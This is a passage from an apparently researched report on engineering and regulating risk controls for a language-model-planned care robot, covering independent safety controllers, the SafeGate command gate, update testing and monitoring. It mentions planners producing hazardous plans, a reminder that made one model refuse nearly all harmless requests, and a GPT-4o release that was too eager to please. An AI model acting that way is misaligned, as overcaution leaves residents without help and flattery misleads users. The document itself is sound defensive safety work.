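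For the planner, safe design means a short list of skills. Removing a skill removes every plan that would have used it. Cutting the list from 12 skills to eight reduces the number of possible six-step plans from nearly three million to about 262,000. A robot should have no skill for some acts. The example robot has none for lifting people or adjusting medical devices, so if the planner outputs a step to turn up someone's oxygen, the robot has no command for doing it.

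Harmless skills can combine into a harmful act. "Pick up" and "put down" are enough to move a walking frame out of its owner's reach. An arm that can lift only one kilogram couldn't carry most walking frames, though it might drag one. A short list of skills also gives little protection if the planner can send free-text instructions to a movement model, because the instructions could describe almost any action.

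### Safety functions outside the language model

Functional safety is the engineering of protection that depends on a control system, such as a sensor that stops the wheels when someone is too close. In the example robot, a separate controller should handle stops and limits on force and speed. It needs its own sensors and the ability to cut power to the motors. The planner can request a movement but must not be able to raise the limits. An interview in Automation World's *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe* describes a similar division, in which AI plans and functional safety runs independently, intervening when conditions become unsafe.

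Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues for this separation because neural networks are not inherently deterministic, so the safety system must behave predictably even when the AI is wrong. Determinism alone isn't enough, since a planner that brings thin water every time is predictable but still unsafe. A better argument is that engineers can work through the ways a simple stop circuit might fail, which nobody can do for a language model. Delay is another reason. If the robot drives at 0.8 metres per second and a cloud model takes a second to respond, the robot travels 80 cm before it starts to brake.

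ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, rates safety functions by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e. Jacobs explains that the required level depends on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A frequently used arm that could hit someone's head needs level d if the person can dodge it and level e if they can't. A frail resident in a chair usually can't, so a care robot may need a more reliable stop than a factory robot making the same movement. The industrial robot standard required level d when Jacobs wrote. Its current edition, ISO (2025), excludes medical and healthcare robots, so it doesn't determine which level the example robot needs.

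Designers show that a safety function reaches its required level by considering how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of failures the system detects, and how the circuit is built. In a single-channel circuit, one fault can lead to an accident. A category 3 system prevents this by duplicating every sensor and control part. Category 4 also protects against undetected faults that accumulate and against a single cause that disables both channels. Two language models that read the same wrong label would fail together, so adding a second model does not give the protection that adding a second sensor usually does.

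Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can estimate a circuit's failure rate from data on its components. For a language model they would have to rely on testing, and by the 3/*n* rule they would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* reports that some standards explicitly exclude AI from high-integrity safety functions, although the people drafting newer ones are looking for credible ways to allow it.

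Sensors also limit what a safety controller can do. According to Jacobs, a pressure-sensitive bumper detects contact reliably but can't prevent it, and a laser scanner measures distance in only one plane. A scanner at shin height would miss a hand reaching for the cup. An early draft of ISO 13482 called for collision avoidance at level e in larger robots that carry people, but noted that sensors might not achieve that level.

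The maker must also decide what happens after a stop. The draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has a clause on moving a robot in an emergency as well as clauses on stopping, speed and force. A care assistant must be able to push the example robot away from a bed or out of a doorway after its motors lose power.

### Hazards a force limit can't detect

A force limit does not stop a robot from bringing someone the wrong drink, because the robot carries plain water and thickened water with much the same grip, at the same speed and along the same path.

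| What goes wrong | Would a limit on force, speed or distance help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings towards someone's face | Yes | Weaker motors |
| The robot reverses into a resident | Yes, if sensors cover the back | A lower reversing speed |
| The robot holds hot tea over a sleeping resident | Probably not, because the arm is slow and touches nobody | A tray |
| A resident gets another person's tablets | No | A program that compares the packet with the schedule |
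| A resident with swallowing problems gets thin water | No | A check of the care plan |
| The planner ignores a call for help | No, because the robot isn't moving | Call bells that also reach staff directly |

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Adding a measure helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the others. A force limit and a plan check complement each other well because they have very different weaknesses, but neither can replace the other.

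### A safety gate before the planner

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, April 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a command before the planner acts on it and then monitors the robot as it works. A language model first receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and a statement of what the robot can do.

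The model looks for hazards in the command alone, then adds the surroundings, then the person. Each time it considers four categories. Physical hazards cover injury and damage, and psychological hazards cover distress, privacy and dignity. Operational hazards arise when a task exceeds the robot's abilities. Consequential hazards are dangers that the robot leaves behind after a task that went smoothly. This gives a matrix of 12 cells. For the daughter's request to take her mother some water, a good analysis might look like this:

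| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Command alone** | Water spills on someone | The robot startles her | The cup is too full to carry level | A spill makes someone slip later |
| **With the surroundings** | The robot hits a chair and drops the cup | The robot enters while a carer is washing her | Two similar cups stand on the counter | The cup is within another resident's reach |
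| **With the person** | She chokes on thin water | The robot reveals her diagnosis | The robot doesn't know who "Mum" is | She drinks the water later, when alone |

The model rates the severity of each hazard and assesses whether the robot could prevent it. It also lists missing information and marks which of it is critical. It is instructed not to assume that an unknown detail about the person is safe.

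SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a library written by people, which sets out the conditions that would prevent it. Fixed rules, with no language model involved, make the decision. The first rule that applies wins:

1. Reject the command if a serious hazard can't be prevented.
2. Ask a question if it is unclear whether a serious hazard can be prevented.
3. Hold the command if a hazard has no template, until someone writes one.
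4. Ask a question if critical information is missing.
5. Ask a question if the model is unsure about a hazard of critical severity.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the conditions from the templates into a "task safety contract". An invariant, such as keeping the cup upright, must hold throughout the task. A guard must hold before a particular action. For example, the robot must confirm the drink's thickness before handing it over. An abort condition, such as a person stepping into the arm's path, stops the task.

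The planner receives the contract in plain language and writes a plan. Before the robot moves, a checking program steps through the plan and works out where each object would be, what the robot would be holding and how close people would be. If the plan still breaks the contract after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command. During the task, SafeGate checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions afterwards. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner cannot override the halt.

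### What the gate's tests showed

The main test used 230 written commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous, and covered only the stages up to the decision. Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate, running on GPT-4o, with two language models that simply judged each command and two earlier frameworks, SELP and RoboGuard, that check commands against constraints.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands that led to a question or hold |
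|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Not possible |

SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands while keeping the robot useful, and neither language model did both alone. By the 3/*n* rule, though, its true rate of authorising unsafe commands could be as high as 3%. The researchers also wrote the first set of hazard templates and supplied the benchmark, so the templates may fit those commands better than residents' requests.

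The last column is more worrying for a care robot. GPT-4o alone held back on nine in ten ambiguous commands, but SafeGate, built on the same model, held back on fewer than three in ten. The request for water in room 12 is ambiguous in the same way, because it omits whether the person can swallow safely. The fixed rules can act only on hazards and unknowns in the language model's output. If swallowing isn't among them, the gate will probably authorise the command.

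In 30 simulated household scenarios, all involving hazardous tasks, SafeGate blocked every task while RoboGuard authorised 28. A system that blocked everything would have scored as well as SafeGate. The researchers also ran the full system on a real robot and describe the monitoring as useful, but give no figures. The evidence for the gate is therefore much better than the evidence for the contracts.

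SafeGate's design would need some changes for a nursing home. When a hazard has no template, SafeGate asks the user to create one, and in room 12 that user could be a visitor or a resident with dementia. The request should go to the maker instead, because a new template is a new risk control and needs its own testing. The halt should also be changed so that the robot can put down a hot drink safely before it stops.

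### Reminders in the prompt and revised answers

Telling the planner to be careful is the easiest risk control to add, but there is little evidence that it works well. Nakao and Takemoto tested a method called Self-Reminder on the 17 models in their benchmark that had violation rates above 80%. They told each model at the start of its instructions to be a responsible AI and not generate harmful content, and repeated the reminder after each command. The mean violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, or about 15 fewer violations per model across the 270 harmful instructions.

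With the reminder, two models got slightly worse, and one small medical model, medgemma-4b-it, became useless as a care robot's planner because its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 7.0% to 96.3%. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that a reminder relies on a model's existing ability to recognize danger, so it does little for models with weak safety training.

The experiment tested only one general reminder, and only on the least safe models, so a specific instruction might work better in a good planner. An instruction such as "Never hand over a drink before checking the care plan" describes an action that the maker can test. But the maker still shouldn't count it as safe design, because the planner can fail to follow an instruction but can't call a skill that doesn't exist.

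Software can also check what a robot says. In *RubRIX* (2026), an evaluator scored language models' answers to carers' questions for risk and suggested changes, and each model then rewrote its own answers. Across six models and more than 20,000 questions, every model's average risk score fell after one rewrite. The same scoring system guided the rewrites and measured the improvement, so the scores may overstate how much safer the answers became.

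*GrandGuard* (2026), which covers older people's conversations with chatbots, uses yes-or-no tests of whether the answer names the risk and whether it avoids encouraging or enabling harm. The example robot could pass both by explaining that thin drinks are dangerous for some people, while its arm hands one over. Chang and colleagues found the same gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it. Checks on speech are useful for questions about symptoms and medicines, but the maker needs a separate check on actions.

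### Asking a member of staff first

The robot can wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. This counts as a protective measure only if the robot enforces the wait, for example by keeping a medicine drawer locked until a nurse responds. An instruction in the manual for nurses to check each packet counts only as information for safety.

The value of an approval depends on what the nurse sees. If the screen shows only the planner's own summary, "evening tablets for room 12", the nurse can't check it against the actual packet. A photograph of the packet label beside the entry in the medicine schedule would let the nurse spot a mix-up. If nobody responds to the approval request, the robot should keep the drawer locked and alert a second person.

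Approving all 40 commands a day at 30 seconds each would take 20 minutes of a nurse's time, and nurses would probably stop reading the requests. Approving only the four medicine deliveries would take two minutes.

Automatic checks can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alerts because most are false. SafeGate held back or rejected six of the 83 safe commands in its benchmark, or about 7%. At that rate, each example robot would block nearly three harmless commands a day. If one command in 10,000 is hazardous, as in the earlier calculation, staff would deal with about 720 false alerts for each real one, and a real one would come roughly every eight months.

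The maker could reduce this by sending staff only the alerts that involve serious harm and letting the robot settle the others by asking a question, such as "Which cup do you mean?"

### Training and warnings

Staff need to know how to stop the robot, how to move it afterwards, and what information it lacks. A warning such as "The robot does not check allergies" is more useful than "Use with care", because a nurse then knows what to do differently. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes such instructions from the disclosure of residual risks, which describes the remaining dangers so that people can decide whether to use the device. A nursing home needs both, preferably before it buys the robot.

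Warnings do little for many of the residents. To benefit from a label saying that a drink is hot, a resident has to notice, understand, remember and act on it, and dementia can interfere with each step. A spoken warning at the moment of handover depends less on memory, but the resident still has to understand it and react in time.

EU law also requires makers to consider the medical and physical conditions of intended users when reducing the risk of use errors. A maker whose robot serves people with dementia therefore can't reasonably rely on warning them as its main control. Visitors are easier to warn, but a grandson on his first visit won't have had any training.

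### Controls for the resident in room 12

The maker has several ways to keep the robot from bringing plain water to the resident in room 12, but each creates a new hazard.

| Control | Level | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carries no drinks | Safe design | Residents who relied on it drink less |
| An ordinary program compares a tag on the cup with the care plan and unlocks the drink only if they match | Protective measure | Someone tags the wrong cup, or a network fault blocks every drink |
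| A member of staff approves each drink | Protective measure | She waits too long, or staff approve without looking |
| The home tells relatives about thickened drinks | Information for safety | A visitor forgets, or learns a diagnosis she should not know |

Having the robot carry no drinks ranks first in the order of preference, but it isn't necessarily the right control. Under the EU regulation, reducing a risk "as far as possible" means reducing it as far as one can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A robot that brings drinks might prevent more harm from dehydration than it causes through choking, but nobody has the data to show that this one does.

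The tag check is probably the best main control, because it doesn't depend on how well the planner handles swallowing risks. The earlier example assumed that 200 requests a day across the fleet would lead to a hazardous delivery, or 73,000 a year. If the tag or the care plan were wrong once in 1,000 times, 73 thin drinks a year would still reach residents who shouldn't have them, and the maker would have to judge whether that is acceptable.

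The rule that sends every visitor's drink request to staff could also cause delays. The fleet would generate 2,000 referrals a day, or two per robot, and if staff missed the five-minute limit for one in 20, 100 people a day would wait too long. A reliable tag check might let the maker relax the rule and refer only the 200 requests for residents with swallowing problems. But the robot would then say "I'll ask a nurse" only for those residents, which would reveal a diagnosis. Referring every visitor's request protects privacy but interrupts staff more often.

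Each new control also belongs in the STPA control diagram, where it needs its own check for the four types of unsafe control action. If staff must approve drinks, for example, they might never approve one, approve the wrong one, or approve it after the person has given up waiting. An approval could also stay valid too long, so the robot delivers a drink at four o'clock that was approved before the care plan changed at three.

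Van Vroonhoven explains that if the remaining risk is too high and the maker can't practicably reduce it, the maker may weigh it against the benefits, using data and published research. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the maker must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. Here, the maker could restrict the robot's use so that only staff bring drinks to residents with swallowing problems. The home would then have to make sure that those residents don't drink less than everyone else.

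### Testing whether a control works

ISO 14971 requires the maker to verify that each control is in place and, separately, that it is effective. The tag check might run correctly on all 1,000 robots and still fail because kitchen staff don't tag the cups at weekends. A trial in a working nursing home might reveal this problem, but an inspection of the software would not.

Van Vroonhoven advises against estimating the risk of an imaginary device that lacks a control the real device always has. If every robot has a tray, the maker needn't calculate how many scalds robots without trays would cause. But a plan check can miss hazardous plans while the rest of the robot works normally, so the maker has to measure how often it misses them.

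BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* describes a guide, ISO/TR 23482-1, that includes tests for the reliability of autonomous decisions. The guide supports ISO 13482, which excludes medical robots, but the example robot's maker could still use some of the guide's methods.

The simplest test of the safety controller is to replace the planner with a program that sends the most dangerous commands it can. The program could drive the robot at a test dummy at full speed, swing the arm towards the dummy's head and ignore every request to stop. The controller should enforce its limits each time. Testers should then check that the robot can still be stopped with the planner's computer switched off and the network disconnected, because a stop that needs either of them isn't independent.

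To test whether a plan check is independent of the planner, testers can list everything both use, such as camera labels, the map, the care-plan database and the model supplier, and then corrupt each item. If changing one label from "water" to "thickened water" makes the planner produce an unsafe plan and the check approve it, the two are not independent for that hazard.

Independence can also be measured. Suppose testers prepare 200 scenes in which handing over a drink would be dangerous. The planner makes a hazardous plan in 40 of them. In the other 160, where it planned safely, the testers insert a hazardous plan by hand. They then run the check on all 200 hazardous plans:

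| Source of the hazardous plan | Plans | Missed by the check | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted by testers | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Made by the planner | 40 | 20 | 50% |

In this invented result, the check fails mostly where the planner fails, so the maker should use 50% in its risk estimate. Similar rates in both rows would be encouraging, but 40 plans is a small sample. Even if the check missed only four of them, its true miss rate could be a little over 20%. If one ordinary request in 10,000 leads to a hazardous plan, collecting 40 such plans would take about 400,000 requests, so it makes sense to build scenes around drinks and medicines instead.

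The maker should test for the new hazards at the same time. It can measure how long residents wait for a drink, how many harmless requests the robot refuses, and whether people with slurred speech wait longer than others. To test for alarm fatigue, it could run simulated shifts in which nurses approve or reject deliveries of dummy packets, a few of them labelled with the wrong name. The nurses should be busy with other work and see as many false alerts as they would on a normal shift, since a rested nurse looking at a single packet will probably catch the error.

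## Handling model updates and monitoring robots in use

The planner can change after the maker has finished testing its risk controls. This is also a problem for regulators because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. The example robot's maker therefore needs to notice changes, test them before release and reverse the bad ones. It also needs to find out what the robots do in real nursing homes.

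### What can change the planner's behaviour

A new model is the most obvious change, but the maker, the nursing home and even the residents can also alter what the planner does.

| Change | Who controls it | How the maker can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier releases it. The maker chooses when to adopt it, until the supplier withdraws the old one. | The supplier's notice and the version name in each reply |
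| Silent change under the same model name | The supplier | Sending the same test requests every night |
| New prompt (the maker's written instructions to the model) | The maker | Its own change records |
| New or reworded skill | The maker | Its own change records |
| Retrieved records, such as care plans | The nursing home | A log of which record the planner read, and when |
| Stored memory of earlier conversations | Anyone who talks to the robot | Regular reviews of what each robot has stored |

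Nightly tests are much better at catching changes that affect many plans than changes that affect few. Suppose the maker sends the planner the same 50 requests every night. If an unannounced model update alters one plan in 20, the chance that at least one plan will differ is 92%. If it alters one plan in 1,000, the chance is only 5%. The planner's ordinary variation also causes some differences, so the maker first has to measure how often plans differ when nothing has changed.

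Adding a skill can change how the robot responds to requests it already handled well. If the planner used to alert staff when a resident said "I'm freezing", adding a skill for fetching blankets might lead it to bring a blanket instead. That is helpful unless the resident is shivering with a fever. The maker should therefore retest old requests whenever it adds a skill.

The planner can misinterpret records even when they are correct. A nurse might write "normal fluids" in a care plan, meaning the usual amount, and the planner might take this to mean the usual thickness.

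Stored memory is the hardest to control. Suppose the daughter in room 12 mentions that her mother loves a glass of cold water at four o'clock. A robot that remembers this could offer her mother water the next day, and the rule that sends visitors' drink requests to staff would not apply because no visitor had asked. After a year, the 1,000 robots would also have 1,000 different memories, and a laboratory robot with an empty memory would represent none of them. The maker could limit memory to a short list of harmless preferences, delete entries after a set time, and bar the robots from using memory to decide who gets drinks or medicines.

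The risk can also change while the software stays the same. If a care home admits ten new residents with swallowing problems, its robots will get hazardous requests more often.

### IEC 62304 and a model that runs elsewhere

IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), the standard usually known as IEC 62304, classifies software that was not developed specifically for the device as "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. An operating system is a typical example, and a general-purpose language model also fits the definition.

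The maker has to specify what it needs from such software and record its name, manufacturer and exact version. For software that could contribute to an injury, it also checks the supplier's published list of known faults. The maker plans for upgrades and for the end of support, analyses changes for new hazards, and approves each change before making it.

These requirements fit a hosted model unevenly:

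- **Version.** The maker can record the exact version only if the supplier offers a dated one and leaves it alone. A general name such as "latest" identifies nothing.
- **Known faults.** A database supplier might report that its software loses records when the disk is full, and the maker can check whether that could happen on its robot. A warning that a language model sometimes makes things up gives the maker nothing so specific to check.
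- **Approval.** The model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change it before the maker has approved anything.
- **Requirements.** The maker can require the model to return only skill names from a list, and a simple program can enforce this. No supplier is likely to promise that its model will always recognise a dangerous drink.

Running a copy of the model on the maker's own hardware solves the version and approval problems but not the other two. The maker should therefore assign the most important safety requirements to software it can specify, such as the program that compares the cup's tag with the care plan.

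The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee revising the standard had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing a second committee draft. The institute does not expect a final draft before 2028, and publication could be delayed until 2029. Until then, the 2006 edition with its 2015 amendment remains current.

The revision may not help much with language models. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the July 2026 working draft puts its guidance on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. The change in scope could matter more, because the proposed edition would cover all "health software", which an earlier draft defined to include software intended specifically for the delivery of care. The standard could then apply to a robot that fetches things in a nursing home but is not a medical device.

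### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A US device maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Changes listed in a predetermined change control plan, like the one the FDA authorised for UpDoc, are an exception. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

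A plan has three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. It also states how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same ones.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and release the update.
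3. The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. Examples include retraining a model on more data of the same kind, accepting input from a new make of sensor, and improving performance for a particular group of patients.

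For the example robot, this suggests the following:

| Planned change | Does it suit a plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the speech recogniser on more recordings of slurred speech | Yes. The use stays the same and the maker can measure the error rate. |
| Support a new model of camera | Probably, if object recognition passes the same tests |
| Allow the robot into bathrooms | Probably not, because this changes where people use it and adds new hazards |
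| Add a skill for lifting residents | No, because this changes the intended use |
| Replace the planner's language model | Doubtful |

It is doubtful that the protocol can cover replacing the language model, because the maker can't describe the change in detail. When the maker retrains its own speech recogniser, it knows which recordings it added and which parts of the software stayed the same. A supplier's new model may differ in every part, and the maker may learn little more than its name, so it would have almost nothing to put in the protocol's section on retraining.

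The FDA does not rule out such a plan and notes that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set of changes. A maker might propose a narrow version in which the supplier, skills and outside checks stay the same and each new model has to pass the same tests. The maker would be wise to discuss this with the agency before submitting anything. UpDoc's plan, the nearest precedent, has no category for replacing a language model.

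Under the plan, if an update fails its pass mark, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a loose camera cable, but it can't keep rerunning the test until the update passes. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) also note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

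If the supplier withdraws the old model in 60 days and the new one fails, the example robot's maker can neither keep the old planner nor release the new one. The maker needs a third option, such as a reduced mode in which staff choose tasks from a fixed menu on a screen.

International rules are moving in the same direction but may not cover the robot's hardware. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for these plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. But Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* says the document covers only software, so it wouldn't help with a new gripper. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed separate guidance on change plans for medical devices in general among the documents the agency planned to finalise that year.

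### Unfinished US guidance and the EU rules

The FDA published its broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), in January 2025 and had not finalised it by autumn 2026. On 1 October 2026, the agency made finalising it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in that period. Makers can use the 2025 draft to prepare, but the final recommendations may differ.

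EU law has no single test for an important change. Under the Medical Device Regulation, if a notified body has certified a maker's quality system, the maker must tell that body about planned substantial changes to the system or to the range of devices it covers. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must also approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The example robot is probably in Class IIa, so its maker should agree with its notified body beforehand which model updates to report.

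The AI Act will add a second test when its high-risk duties begin in August 2028. It will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the maker planned in advance are exempt if the system keeps learning after sale, but the example planner doesn't learn in use. Its maker could still argue that a documented procedure for replacing the model makes a new version "planned". It is unclear whether a notified body would accept a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

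Under a third test, a robot model already on sale in August 2028 loses its exemption from the new duties if a design change is "significant". A maker could reach different answers under the three tests, so it should record its reasoning for each.

### Testing an update on paired cases

Suppose the supplier releases a new model and the maker runs both versions on the same 270 test cases. The old version fails 17 and the new one fails 12, so the failure rate falls from 6.3% to 4.4%. This looks like an improvement, but the totals hide which cases changed:

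| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 249 | 4 |
| **Old version fails** | 9 | 8 |

The new version fixes nine failures and introduces four. The other 257 cases can't show which version is better, because both versions gave the same result. If the versions were equally good, each of the 13 changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, a form of McNemar's test, calculates how often 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to four:

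p = 2 × [C(13,0) + C(13,1) + C(13,2) + C(13,3) + C(13,4)] / 2¹³ = 2 × 1,093 / 8,192 ≈ 0.27

C(13,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 13. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time, so the test doesn't show that the new version is better or that the two versions are equally good. With three times as many cases and the same proportions, there would be 27 fixes and 12 new failures, and p would fall to about 0.02.

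Even that wouldn't justify releasing the update, because the average says nothing about how dangerous each failure is. The four new failures need their own hazard analysis, which might look like this:

| Request | What the new version does | Consequence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor asks for water for her mother | Fetches it instead of asking staff | The resident could choke, but the tag check keeps the cup locked | Fix the planner, because the tag check is now the only protection |
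| A cleaner asks the robot to clear the floor | Moves a walking frame out of reach | The resident could get up without it and fall | Block the release |
| A resident says her chest feels tight | Asks three questions before alerting staff | Help arrives late | Block the release |
| A resident asks for "boiling hot" tea | Refuses | She goes without a drink | Correct it and check for similar refusals |

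If the nine fixed failures were all about cardigans, the update would make the robot more dangerous while lowering its failure rate.

Some of the 13 changes may also be random variation. The maker can run the old version twice on all 270 cases and count how many results differ. If 11 do, most of the 13 changes may be random. Repeating the four new failures 20 times each would show whether the new version fails every time or only occasionally. An occasional failure can still be serious, so the maker shouldn't dismiss one because the planner passed on the second try.

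The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the version just before the update. The comparison with the original reveals gradual decline. If each of five updates made the planner fail one more request in 100, each update might look acceptable, but together they would add five failures per 100 requests.

### Releasing an update and reversing it

The maker should first pin the model by calling a dated version, so that the model changes only when the maker decides. It should also pin the prompt, the skill list and the checking software, and treat the whole set as one release. If it later goes back to the old model but keeps the new prompt, it will run a combination that nobody has tested.

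Each model update needs to be tested on two sets of cases. A fixed set lets engineers compare versions, but if they see the same cases every few months, they will gradually adjust the prompt to pass them. The FDA asks device makers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. A fresh set, drawn from recent requests and used once, shows whether the improvement carries over to new cases. Neither set can reveal a fault it doesn't measure. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please because its tests didn't measure that fault.

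Next, the new version can run in shadow mode in nursing homes, writing a plan for each real request while the robot acts on the old version's plan. The full fleet would produce 40,000 pairs of plans a day. If the two plans differed in 5% of pairs, reviewers would have 2,000 pairs to read, or about 33 hours of work at a minute each. They could read every pair that involved a drink, a medicine or a call for help, and sample the rest.

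This method won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, as in the eight cases that both failed in the paired test. It also shows only the new version's first plan, not how the planner would react to what happens next.

The maker can then release the update in stages:

| Stage | Commands carried out | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for two weeks | 5,600 | At most one hazardous plan in about 1,900 |
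| 100 robots for eight days | 32,000 | At most one in about 10,700 |
| All 1,000 robots | 40,000 a day | Continued monitoring |

These bounds use the 3/*n* rule and assume that somebody would notice every hazardous plan. The first homes should include residents with swallowing and speech problems, because a first stage with only easier cases would provide little evidence about them. Robots should update while docked and when staff are around. The FDA also asks how makers will check critical safety features after an update, so each robot could test its stop button and its alert to staff before resuming work.

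Testing, two weeks in shadow mode and both small stages would take about six weeks even if nothing went wrong, so 30 days' notice before a supplier withdraws a model would be too short. The example robot's maker should ask for at least three months' notice, in writing.

Rolling back to the previous release depends on the same agreement, because the supplier has to keep the old model available. The maker should practise a rollback before each release. It should also decide what to do with anything the robots stored in memory while running the new version, since the old planner might interpret it differently.

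### What to record

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct what the planner knew and what the robot did. For each command, the example robot should record:

- the request as the speech software transcribed it, and whether it came from a resident, a visitor or staff
- the versions of the model, prompt, skill list and checking software
- the records and memories that the planner used
- the plan, the result of each check and any approval
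- whether the planner, a skill or a person started each movement
- stops, unusual forces, and what happened in the end

Near misses provide much more information than injuries. In the earlier calculation, the fleet had 7.3 harms a year but reached a hazardous situation 146 times, or nearly three times a week. If an update doubled the rate, the maker would expect about 22 hazardous situations in four weeks instead of 11. It would expect about one injury in that time instead of half of one, which is too few to notice a difference.

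The robot can detect some near misses by itself. For example, if it holds out a hot drink for 20 seconds and nobody takes it, the resident may be asleep. For near misses that the robot can't detect, a button labelled "That was wrong" would let a care assistant report a problem in a second, and the manufacturer's staff could work out later what had happened.

Staff overrides, such as stopping the robot or cancelling a delivery, are another useful signal. If staff normally override 2% of commands, a group of 100 robots would have about 80 overrides a day, and more than 107 would be unlikely by chance if overrides were independent. They probably aren't, since one bad corridor can cause several, so the maker should set its threshold from past records. A drop in overrides can also be a warning, because staff may have stopped watching the robots. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary deliveries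 each month would help the maker tell whether the robots are making fewer mistakes or staff are missing them.

The maker should decide in advance what will trigger a withdrawal and how much to withdraw:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One medicine handed to the wrong person | Disable medicine deliveries on all robots the same day |
| Overrides above the threshold for two days | Return that group of robots to the previous release |
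| Nightly test shows an unexplained change in the model | Switch to the reduced mode until the supplier explains it |
| Serious injury with an unknown cause | Stop the skill involved on all robots and preserve the logs |

Disabling one skill is often safer than stopping every robot, because a care home may depend on the robots to answer call bells. Each home still needs a written plan for a night without the robots.

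### Recording in bedrooms

Many of the most important events happen in bedrooms, where residents undress, wash and receive care. Continuous video would help investigators, but it would also record these private moments, along with visitors and staff who never agreed to be filmed.

The robot could instead keep the last 30 seconds of video in temporary storage and save it only after a stop, an override or an unusual force. The rest of the time, it could record object labels, positions and forces without images. There would then be no video of some errors that nobody notices, such as giving someone the wrong drink.

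Text logs also contain private information. A record of six requests for help to the toilet in one night reveals something about a resident's health even without her name. European data protection law gives health data special protection and requires organisations to collect no more than they need. The AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so the maker can't delete everything after a week. But it can limit who reads the logs, separate names from events, and delete audio once the transcription has served its purpose.

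Consent is difficult when a resident has dementia. A relative or legal representative may be able to decide for her, but she may still dislike having a camera in her room. Staff should be able to send the robot out and to block its camera with a physical cover. The robot shouldn't hand anything over while its camera is covered.

### When makers and nursing homes must report

If the example robot is a medical device, its maker must report certain events to regulators. In the US, nursing homes also have reporting duties.

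| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US maker | A death or serious injury the robot may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is necessary to protect public health |
| US nursing home | A death the robot may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the maker | Ten working days |
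| US nursing home | A serious injury the robot may have caused or contributed to | The maker | Ten working days |
| EU maker | A serious incident | National authority | 15 days; ten for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; two for a serious public health threat |
| EU maker | A statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk | National authority | As set out in the maker's monitoring plan |

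A near miss with no broken parts is harder to classify. Suppose the robot hands unthickened water to the resident in room 12 and a nurse takes it away in time. US rules count a failure to perform as intended as a malfunction, but a maker might argue that the robot did what its designers intended. The EU definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious harm, but the maker still has to decide whether the planner's choice was a malfunction. Reporting doubtful cases is the safer policy, because makers who interpret the rules differently could otherwise leave the same design mistake unreported.

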